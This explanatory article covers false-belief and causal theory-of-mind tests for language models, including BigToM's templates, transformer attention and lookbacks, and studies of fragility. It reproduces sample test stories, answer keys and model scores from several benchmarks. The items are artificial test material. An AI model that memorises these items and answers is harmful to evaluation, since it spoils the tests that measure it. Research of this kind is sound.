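# Causal theory-of-mind tests for language models and the lookback mechanism

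## Background: false-belief tests and how a transformer moves information

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. For example, a man uses it when he sees his neighbour pat her pockets at the front door and walk back to her car, and concludes that she wants her keys and thinks she left them there. Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the early 1980s, often with short stories in which a character misses something important. Researchers now give similar stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

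Causal theory-of-mind tests, which come out of developmental psychology, are a stricter form of these stories. Their designers start from an explicit chain of cause and effect (what a character perceives, what she believes and wants, what she does) so they can change one link and hold the others fixed. Other researchers have looked inside models as they answer and found signs of a retrieval process, the lookback, which depends on the models' internal design. In a lookback, a model uses a stored reference to fetch information from an earlier word in the story.

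### Why the belief has to be false

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called a system of inferences about mental states a "theory" because nobody can observe those states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.

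Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they admitted that this first experiment could not prove this. Sarah had been reaching and climbing for things all her life, so she might have picked whichever photograph completed a familiar sequence, without considering what the actor wanted.

Commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a further gap, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates. Suppose you know that there is chocolate in a basket, and you see someone searching for food. You could correctly predict that she will look in the basket without considering her beliefs. Predictions based on the facts differ from predictions based on someone's beliefs only when those beliefs are false.

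Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moved the object, and the children had to point to where the character would look on his return. According to the study's abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases.

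Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 so that children with autism could take it, and their version became the standard one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. This is a false-belief task, in which a character misses a change in the world and the right answer matches the character's outdated belief. In the matching true-belief version, Sally stays and watches, so the right answer is the box.

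Experimenters need both versions, because a crude rule can pass either one alone:

| Version | Where the marble is | Where Sally thinks it is | Rule: name the real location | Rule: name the first location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally watches the move (true belief) | box | box | right | wrong |
| Sally is away (false belief) | box | basket | wrong | right |

A model can pass both only if its answer depends on whether Sally saw the move. This is a much better test, but a model could still pass it by following a third rule, which is to name the first location whenever the text mentions that the character left.

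As their title suggests, Bloom and German did not want psychologists to treat the task as a measure of theory of mind. Passing takes more than theory of mind, since a child must also follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she ought to. Theory of mind also includes abilities the task doesn't test, such as attributing goals and understanding pretence, which children have long before they can pass. Bloom and German therefore put little weight on failure but more on success, and wrote that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed "would be big news". Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they often pass and researchers dispute what that means.

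### Why a right answer from a language model is ambiguous

On simple items, accuracy no longer distinguishes the leading models from people. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used stories in which two characters each paint a cup, an observer sees only one of them do it, and the model must complete a sentence about what colour the observer thinks the cup is. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, neither of which is recent, made no errors. But a model could answer correctly by tracking what the observer saw, by recalling a similar story, or by using a surface feature of the text that happens to match the right answer.

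Recall is a more serious worry for models than for children. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that false-belief stories are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might have memorised particular stories or learned a template of their events. Writing new stories deals with memorisation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write forty new false-belief tasks by hand; GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. New stories do much less to rule out a learned template, because a story with new names and containers can still follow the old sequence (someone puts a thing down and leaves, then the thing is moved). A model that has learned to finish that sequence with the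 first location will appear to understand the character's false belief.

Surface cues are easier to miss, and Steele and colleagues designed their stories so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last value mentioned or by copying the only value in the text. To check for copying, they asked a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks about the colour of a cup. The model scored 0.94 when the story mentioned only one colour, but 0.28 when it mentioned both the believed colour and the real one. Choosing between the two at random would have given 0.50, but the model tended to name the real colour. The 0.94 therefore measured copying and is not evidence about whether the model tracks beliefs.

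A cue can also influence a system that does track what characters know. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on twelve stories in sixteen versions each. The versions varied whether the character was present when the object moved, which location the text mentioned first and which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence read "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". In 14 of the 41 models, the preferred answer shifted reliably with what the character could know. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, against 82.7% for people and an average of 56.4% for the whole sample. These models were small by current standards, so the scores have dated, but the finding about wording is more durable. Compared with "looks", "thinks" pushed both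 models and people towards the false-belief answer. The wording affected people about as much as it affected some of the models, but people responded more strongly than any model to what the character actually knew. Evidently a reader can use the cue and the character's belief at the same time, and a single right answer doesn't show how much each contributed.

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory of mind into two steps, first recognizing that a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind and then drawing the correct inference. A model that is asked directly what Sally believes doesn't have to take the first step, and they argue that the rest is largely a logic problem.

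Premack and Woodruff faced a similar question about whether Sarah, a chimpanzee, was recognizing familiar sequences or attributing mental states, and they could only try to settle it by devising more tests for her. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation that produces the answer.

### How a transformer works

The models in these experiments are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. If the text ends "Sally will look for the marble in the", the model's answer is whichever of "basket" and "box" scores higher.

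A layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. If $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

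The two added terms come from the two parts of a layer, attention and a small feed-forward network (the "MLP", for multilayer perceptron). Because layers only add to the vector, what one layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can write to different subspaces, small sets of directions that need not interfere with one another. The vector at the word "basket" can therefore hold more than the word's meaning. It could also record that the basket was the first container in the story, or that Sally used it.

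The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the model outputs "basket" at the end of the question, attention must have carried information there from the story. Each layer contains attention heads that work in parallel and add their outputs together. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model used in several belief-tracking experiments, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

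A head computes three vectors from the residual stream, using matrices that training has fixed. For a receiving position $t$ and a source position $s$, these are a query, a key and a value:

$$\mathbf{q}_t = W_Q\,\mathbf{r}_t, \qquad \mathbf{k}_s = W_K\,\mathbf{r}_s, \qquad \mathbf{v}_s = W_V\,\mathbf{r}_s.$$

It compares the query with each available key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

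$$\alpha_{t\to s} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_u/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t\to s}\,\mathbf{v}_s.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that number. Suppose "basket" and "box" are the only tokens being scored, and their scaled scores are 4 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so "basket" gets 95% of the weight and "box" gets 5%. The vector that the head adds to the receiving position then comes almost entirely from "basket".

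The match between query and key determines which positions a head reads from, and the value determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit (after $W_O$ and $W_V$), and they stress that the two are separable. Lookbacks rely on this separation, which lets a head find a word by one property and return another. For example, a head might match on "first container in the story" and return the word "basket". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory in which the attention weights pick out the addresses that match a request and the output is an average of the contents stored there.

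Attention in these models runs only from later tokens back to earlier ones, which is why the sums above stop at $t$. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this rule in the part of their model that generates text by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. So when a question comes after a story, the vectors at the story's tokens do not depend on the question. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is why a model would store information beside references that can locate it later, since it cannot work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

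The rule applies within the story as well. The sentence where Anne moves the marble cannot change the vectors at the earlier sentence where Sally put it down. If a later sentence adds that Sally was watching through the window, that information can affect only the vectors at that sentence and after it. Layers also run in order, and a head can read only what earlier layers have written, so a retrieval whose second step depends on the result of the first needs at least two layers. Experimenters can look for such steps by copying activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) from one story into another, layer by layer, and checking whether the answer changes.

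Prakash and colleagues ask whether language models answer these tests with a systematic solution or by superficial statistical association. Experiments on a model's activations can do much to settle that question, but it is harder to determine what a systematic solution would show. A systematic procedure for finding what Sally believes might be a procedure for reasoning about minds, or it might be a general method for tracking which facts in a text go with which names, with Sally's belief as one more fact linked to her name.

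## How BigToM builds tests from a causal template

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced BigToM, a set of 5,000 causal theory-of-mind test items. They objected that psychologists had written few test stories, and that models' training data might have included close variants of the Sally-Anne task. They also criticized ToMi, a larger set that a program generates from fixed sentences, because its stories often left it unclear who could see what and required the reader to track several people and containers at once. ToMi also lacked control conditions, they noted, so one could not tell from a wrong answer which step had failed.

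### From causal graph to test item

Gandhi and colleagues worked in three stages. First they drew a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. What a person perceives causes what she believes, and her beliefs and desires together cause what she does. Laid out in story order, the graph becomes a causal template, a story skeleton with one slot for each variable. Their main example is about a barista named Noor:

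| Slot | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor works in a busy coffee shop. |
| Desire | She wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. |
| Percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| Belief | She believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Causal event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. |
| Percept of the event | Noor sees the swap, or she does not. |
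| Action | What Noor does if she thinks the pitcher holds almond milk, or what she does if she thinks it holds oat milk. |

In the second stage, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, along with the questions and answer options. The prompt included three finished examples and instructions to use unusual names and varied settings, keep what the character knows out of the first percept, and keep the character out of the causal event. The researchers had tried two earlier OpenAI models, but these made too many common-sense mistakes even when they checked and revised their own stories. GPT-4 broke the template's structure 2% to 3% of the time, and the researchers discarded those attempts. The final set has 200 filled templates, including one in which an octopus opens a pearl diver's oyster and one in which a hiker does not notice the fog rolling in.

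In the third stage, the researchers assembled the test items. To make a true-belief item, they joined the sentences up to the swap, added the one in which Noor sees it, and asked whether she believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. To make the matching false-belief item, they replaced the sentence in which Noor sees the swap with one saying she doesn't. The rest of the story stays the same, so if a model's answer changes, the change must come from whether Noor saw the swap. Such pairs are also useful for studying activations, and Prakash and colleagues ran some of their lookback experiments on BigToM stories.

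Each template yields 25 conditions. The question can call for any of three inferences, Noor can know about the event or not, the story can state her initial belief or omit it, and the event can be the swap or something irrelevant, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conditions. In the last condition, the story ends after Noor fills the pitcher, and the question is what she believes is in it. The 200 templates yield 5,000 items in total.

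### The three inferences as probabilities

Write $P$ for Noor's percept of the event (she saw the swap or she didn't), $B$ for her belief about the pitcher afterwards, $D$ for her desire and $A$ for her action. Forward belief goes from percept to belief:

$$\Pr(B \mid P).$$

If Noor saw the swap, she almost certainly believes the pitcher holds almond milk, and if she didn't, she almost certainly still believes it holds oat milk.

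In forward action, the story stops at the same point but the question is what Noor will do. Nothing in the story gives her current belief, so the reader has to consider each belief she might hold, weighted by how likely it is:

$$\Pr(A \mid P, D) = \sum_{B} \Pr(A \mid B, D)\,\Pr(B \mid P).$$

Backward belief leaves out whether Noor saw the swap and adds what she did next. The reader must work back from the action to the belief behind it, without knowing the percept either:

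$$\Pr(B \mid A, D) \;\propto\; \sum_{P} \Pr(A \mid B, D)\,\Pr(B \mid P)\,\Pr(P).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that one computes the right-hand side for each belief and then divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to one.

The second and third formulas include weights that Gandhi and colleagues omit. For forward action, they sum $\Pr(A \mid P, D, B)$ over beliefs, and for backward belief, they sum the same term over both percepts and beliefs. Read literally, neither formula gives the required quantity, because an unweighted sum can exceed one and the double sum adds together the beliefs that the reader is supposed to choose between. The formulas were probably meant as shorthand for which variables are hidden. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write out the backward inference in full, with further sums over the person's earlier belief and possible goals. BigToM's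 stories supply the goal and the origin of the earlier belief, so the shorter formula above omits those sums.

Some invented numbers show how the backward inference works. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that Noor saw the swap, and that her belief always follows what she saw. If she thinks the pitcher holds oat milk, she serves the drink with probability 0.95. If she thinks it holds almond milk, she serves it with probability 0.1, perhaps because the queue is long. Now she serves the drink:

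$$\Pr(\text{oat} \mid \text{serves}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.475}{0.525} \approx 0.90.$$

If she had poured the milk away and started again, the same numbers would give about 0.95 for "almond". (Leaving out the weights in the forward-action formula would make the "probability" that she serves the drink 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05.)

Inferring a belief from an action depends on the action being informative. If Noor would wipe the counter whatever she believed, seeing her do it would leave the probability of each belief at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case from BigToM, in which a florist named Kavya starts to arrange roses that a monkey has damaged. Their system, AutoToM, has a language model estimate the separate probabilities and then combines them by Bayes' rule. At first it ignored Kavya's action and gave a probability of 0.50 that she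 thought the roses were fresh. It could answer the question only after it added her action and her goal. Even an informative action only makes one belief more likely than the other, whereas a forward-belief item practically states the cause of the answer.

### Why a false-belief item needs its twin

Gandhi and colleagues give credit for a false-belief item only if the model also passes the true-belief version of the same story. Otherwise, as with Sally's marble, a model could earn credit by ignoring the change. This happened often. When the story stated Noor's initial belief, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, passed 98% of the false-belief items on forward belief but only 27% of the true-belief ones. It passed both versions of 25% of the stories, the rate expected from random guessing.

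The twin does not catch everything, which is one reason for the controls. In the main control an irrelevant event replaces the swap: a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink. The milk stays the same, so the right answer is "oat" whether or not she notices. Three crude strategies fare as follows on the belief questions:

| Strategy | Swap, Noor sees it | Swap, she doesn't | Musician, she notices | Musician, she doesn't |
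|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name what was in the pitcher first | wrong | right | right | right |
| Name what is in the pitcher now | right | wrong | right | right |
| Say "almond" if she saw something happen, otherwise "oat" | right | right | wrong | right |

The third strategy passes both twins and fails only on the musician story. But a high score on the controls is weak evidence by itself. Almond milk never appears in the musician story, so a model can pass by choosing the only answer the story mentions, much as the small model that Steele and colleagues tested copied the only colour it had read. In 2023 even GPT-3.5 passed at least 98% of the belief controls.

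The other control is whether the story includes a sentence stating Noor's initial belief. The sentence should make the question easier by saving the reader an inference, but in the true-belief version it also supplies a wrong answer. On true-belief items for forward belief, adding it cut GPT-3.5's score from 81% to 35% and that of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, from 97% to 62%. GPT-4 dropped from 99% to 91%. These models evidently tended to repeat the stated belief even after Noor had watched the milk change.

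### The scores of 2023

The table shows the share of stories on which each model passed both twins. The models saw no worked example, and the stories did not state the initial belief.

| Model (2023) | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Claude-2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
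| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

These scores are now out of date, but they show that the three inferences differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-4 easily led on the forward inferences but did not lead on the backward one.

On the backward test, GPT-4 passed 86% of the true-belief items, 53% of the false-belief items, and both items in 40% of the stories. By subtraction, it passed only the true-belief item in about 46% of the stories, only the false-belief item in about 13%, and neither in about 1%. Each question has two options, so passing exactly one item means giving the same answer to both. In roughly three out of five stories, then, GPT-4's answer did not depend on what the character did, and in most of those it gave the real state of the world. When the stories stated the initial belief, GPT-4 passed 62% of the true-belief items and 77% of the false-belief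 items, and again passed both in 40% of the stories. Its answer still did not depend on the action in about as many stories, but now it more often gave the initial belief.

LLaMA-65B also scored 0.40, but it made quite different mistakes from GPT-4. It failed both twins in about 31% of the stories, which GPT-4 almost never did.

People also found the backward inference hard. Twenty participants read stories that stated the initial belief, and they answered 82% of true-belief and 72% of false-belief items correctly. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had found out the truth. That fits the calculation above, where there was still a one-in-ten chance that Noor knew about the swap, given that she served the drink.

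The participants had seen instructions and an example, so comparing them with GPT-4 needs some care. Given one example, GPT-4 passed both twins in 49% of the stories that stated the initial belief. Given an example with its reasoning written out, it passed both in 65%. Gandhi and colleagues are wary of the 65% figure because a model can solve most of the items by copying the example's pattern of reasoning.

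### A test that a model wrote

One objection to BigToM is that it is circular, because GPT-4 wrote the stories and answers and then scored highest on them. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing the stories is a different task from solving them. A model filling in a template adds one causal step at a time and can see the earlier facts, whereas a model answering an item has to infer something the researchers have removed. GPT-4's score of 0.40 on backward belief supports this reply, because a model that could solve whatever it could write would have scored far higher.

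They also ran a check. Claude-2 filled 30 new templates, which gave 750 items, and both models took both tests:

| Model tested | Items by Claude-2 | Items by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-2 | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.8% | 86.1% |

On average, neither model did noticeably better on its own stories. Claude-2 did slightly worse on the test it had written, and GPT-4 beat it there too. A statistical test found no advantage for a model on its own stories (p = 0.62), though with 30 templates it could have missed a small one. Some individual scores did differ. GPT-4's score for passing both twins on forward action, without a stated initial belief, was 0.57 on Claude-2's stories and 0.79 on its own. Still, the overall results make a large advantage unlikely. The comparison cannot detect assumptions that both models share, such as what a barista would do next, and those assumptions determine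 the answer key.

That makes human judgments of the stories important. Two of the authors checked 100 templates and found that 92% and 96% followed the intended structure. Two hundred online participants then rated items for clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity. On average, they rated BigToM 1.15 points higher than SocialIQa, a large collection of social questions written by crowdworkers, and 0.26 points higher than stories written by researchers. However, they rated only forward-belief items, and the backward-belief items are the most open to doubt.

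The authors estimate that about 3% of the items contain errors of common sense. One of their printed examples is at least confusing. Azola, a teacher, believes that a book she ordered is in the package on her doorstep. The wind blows the package away, and a neighbour leaves another package, containing a scarf, in its place. Azola then retrieves the original package, and the answer marked correct is that she believes "the package" contains a scarf. It is unclear which package the question is about.

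A subtler fault affects Noor's story. The prompt told GPT-4 to keep the character out of the causal event, but in the full sentence the coworker swaps the milk "while Noor is attending to another task". Kavya's monkey likewise sneaks in "unbeknownst to her". In a backward-belief item the reader isn't supposed to know whether the character noticed, and these phrases suggest that she did not. If such a phrase lowered the chance that Noor saw the swap from 0.5 to 0.2, then in the worked example the probability that she believes the milk is oat would be 0.97 if she serves the drink, while the probability that she believes it is almond would be only 0.82 if she starts again. Such hints make the false-belief version easier and the true-belief version harder. There is no sign that GPT-4 used them, since without a stated initial belief it did much worse on the false-belief version.

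The stories are also alike in form, though their content varies widely. When Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the 200 templates, it found 154 kinds of thing that change and 76 kinds of change, whereas the classic tasks mostly move an object from one place to another. But the sentences come in the same order and use much the same syntax, so a model could learn the pattern of a BigToM item. Gandhi and colleagues suggest having a model paraphrase the stories. Other researchers have made more adversarial changes to false-belief stories, and models did worse on them. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, object to the format itself because it reduces a belief to one of a few exclusive options, while real decisions draw on several beliefs that affect one another.

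### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, also found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM. They had 510 people answer 600 randomly chosen items online and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. On these, nearly every model they tested, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's o1, scored between 94% and 99% without special prompting.

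People were wrong on 18% to 28% of BigToM's backward-belief items in 2023, so a filter that demands 90% agreement must remove many items that are merely hard. Its results therefore don't show that more than half of BigToM is broken. Zhang and colleagues recorded 82.4% for GPT-4o on BigToM, while Kim and colleagues found 98.0% on the filtered items. Much of that gap probably comes from stories on which people disagree too. Zhang and colleagues also recorded 86.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 77.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. AutoToM, with GPT-4o supplying the probabilities, reached 86.9%, so working through Bayes' rule explicitly added 4.5 points to GPT-4o's score.

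More recent scores are numerically similar, but the scoring was more lenient. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve small or inexpensive models on 1,200 BigToM items, half of them controls, and scored each item separately, without the rule about twins. Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, scored highest, at 89.2%. GPT-5.6-Luna, set to low effort, scored 85.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.5%. A model that always named the initial state would pass every control and every false-belief item, and would score 75%. Six of the twelve models scored between 73.9% and 78.3%.

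GPT-5.6-Luna did better than that, though unevenly. Excluding the controls, it answered 92% of the action questions correctly but only 65% of the belief questions, which include the backward ones. GPT-4's 2023 scores average about 92% over the same 24 conditions, higher than any of the twelve. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the selection of stories differed, but a score in the eighties on this mixture is no evidence of progress since 2023. Chung and colleagues also cannot rule out that BigToM was in the models' training data, since the items have been public for three years.

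Backward inference still separates models. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (Hu and Zhu, 2026) tested three models with fewer than four billion parameters. All three were at ceiling on the forward inferences, which much larger models had failed in 2023. On backward belief across all 200 templates, where guessing would give 50%, they scored between 57.5% and 86% on true-belief items and between 40% and 46.5% on false-belief items.

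Hu and Zhu then changed only how the models produced their answers, without any further training. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites part of a draft answer and tends to keep the version that the model rates as more probable overall, becoming stricter as it goes. This raised the scores, most of all on false beliefs, so at least some of the failures came from the way the models generated text and not from what they had learned. The written reasoning often improved as well. In one story, Carlos asks a neighbour to open a valve, and the model made the backward inference correctly, reasoning that he would have no need to ask if he thought the valve was already open. Scores on separate items can't be used to determine whether a model's backward answers agree with its own forward predictions.

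Some of the accuracy gains from the other ways of producing answers came from mistakes that happened to lead to the right option, which is a reason to distrust accuracy alone. In one true-belief story, LLaMA-3.2-3B correctly stated that rainfall had made a river overflow and opened a valve, but then concluded that the valve must have been open before the rain.

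## Whether success survives changes to the stories

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a paper arguing that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. Later that month another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that the best model Kosinski had tested failed when a few words of the stories were changed. Other researchers have since tested many more models without settling the dispute, partly because both sets of scores can be correct.

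### The case for ability

Kosinski used two kinds of false-belief task. One follows the Sally-Anne pattern. In the other, a container holds something unexpected. For example, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability when completing a sentence about what Sam believes, and "popcorn" 100% when completing one about what she sees when she opens the bag. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in the version Kosinski published in 2024. Kosinski argued that either such models have theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists have given children for decades do not measure it.

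Two larger studies from 2024 supported the case that language models have theory-of-mind ability. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on several kinds of test, and wrote new items for each test that was already public. People and all three models answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 also scored higher than people on irony, hints and a set of stories about lies and misunderstandings.

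GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible just after the friend has bought them and put them up. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer to this kind of question is "no" in every story. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, while LLaMA2-70B scored 100% in all but one of its runs. But when Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so its low score came from caution. Further variants suggested that LLaMA2 simply tended to say that people didn't know things, which probably explains its high score.

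Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested nested mental states, such as what one character thinks another wants a third to believe. They wrote seven stories with true-or-false statements and kept them offline. GPT-4, which they ran in January 2024, judged 89% of the statements about mental states correctly, compared with 90% for people. On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant and was based on only fourteen different statements. On statements with one less level of nesting, people did significantly better, scoring 98% to GPT-4's 82%.

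Street and colleagues collected over 29,000 human answers and based the 90% human score on the majority answer to each statement. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%. A typical person would probably have scored below 90%, which makes GPT-4's result look stronger. Even so, the researchers declined to conclude that GPT-4 had theory of mind in the human sense.

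### The case from fragility

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes that should alter the answer for anyone who understands what the character knows. In his first altered story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before and reads its label, which says "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic and contains popcorn and no chocolate. Sam can see the popcorn, but as the answer to what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

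He made seven more changes, four of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves it to a box:

| Change to the story | Wrong ending | GPT-3.5's probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
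| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

Two crude rules, believing the label and naming the place where the object was first, would produce all eight errors. Ullman also found that the label had a strong effect when Sam read it at the end of the story, which suggests a preference for whatever the text mentioned last. But that preference cannot explain the cat stories, since the basket comes first. The last row is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Its wording is a little odd, though, because it says that Mark doesn't know what happened while he was away, even though he moved the cat himself.

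The errors also depended on the wording of the question. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate" (58% to 36%) when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had reported an error on this sentence too in an earlier version of the paper, but he traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which made "chocolate" the more likely ending.

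Ullman tested one model on a handful of altered stories and argued that this was enough. For example, if a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. This reasoning assumes that the altered stories are hard only for a system that lacks the ability being tested.

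Natalie Shapira, who later worked on the lookback experiments, led a broader 2024 study of whether models have a "neural theory of mind" or resemble Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Hu and colleagues report that the models failed on adversarial items, which were written to defeat shortcuts, and that Shapira's group attributed the models' successes to shallow heuristics. Some shortcuts don't depend on the story's structure. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might answer "kitchen" only because forks are usually in kitchens.

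### Searching for hard stories

Researchers who alter stories by hand can be accused of choosing convenient ones. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for test stories with a system called ExploreToM. A language model first proposes characters, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation. An ordinary program then builds the plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. The researchers coded when each action can happen and how it changes the world and each character's beliefs. Characters can also watch in secret or get distracted without anyone noticing. The program therefore tracks who believes what at every step and can write questions and correct answers without a language model.

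It then looks for plots that a chosen model misunderstands, using a standard search method called A\*. Each unfinished story $s$ gets a score, and the search extends low-scoring stories first:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = 0.1 \times (1 - p(s)).$$

Here $g(s)$ is the share of questions about the story so far that the model answers correctly, and $p(s)$ is the share of 50 random continuations that would meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 30 of the 50 continuations qualify, the score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The search would extend that story before one on which the model answers 70% correctly, even if all of the second story's continuations qualified.

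On ExploreToM's stories, accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. These were each model's worst results across eighteen groups of stories. On other groups, GPT-4o reached 77% and Llama 75%. ExploreToM's search favors stories that the model gets wrong, so its results set a lower bound on how well the model does with ordinary stories made from the same actions. With a more extreme selection, a model that understands 900 out of 1,000 stories would score 0% if a researcher kept only the other 100. In a random sample of questions from the stories selected against each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Unlike the figures above, these scores include questions about nested beliefs.

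Still, ambiguous questions explain few of the failures. When the researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the program's answers on 99. GPT-4o also scored only 68% on stories that the search had selected to be difficult for Llama.

The models may have been failing at something more basic than theory of mind. On about half of the questions, every character would give the same answer, so answering correctly requires only keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, and 58% of the questions on which characters' beliefs differed. Llama got 31% and 49%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably track the state of the world, which they need to do before they can track anyone's beliefs about it.

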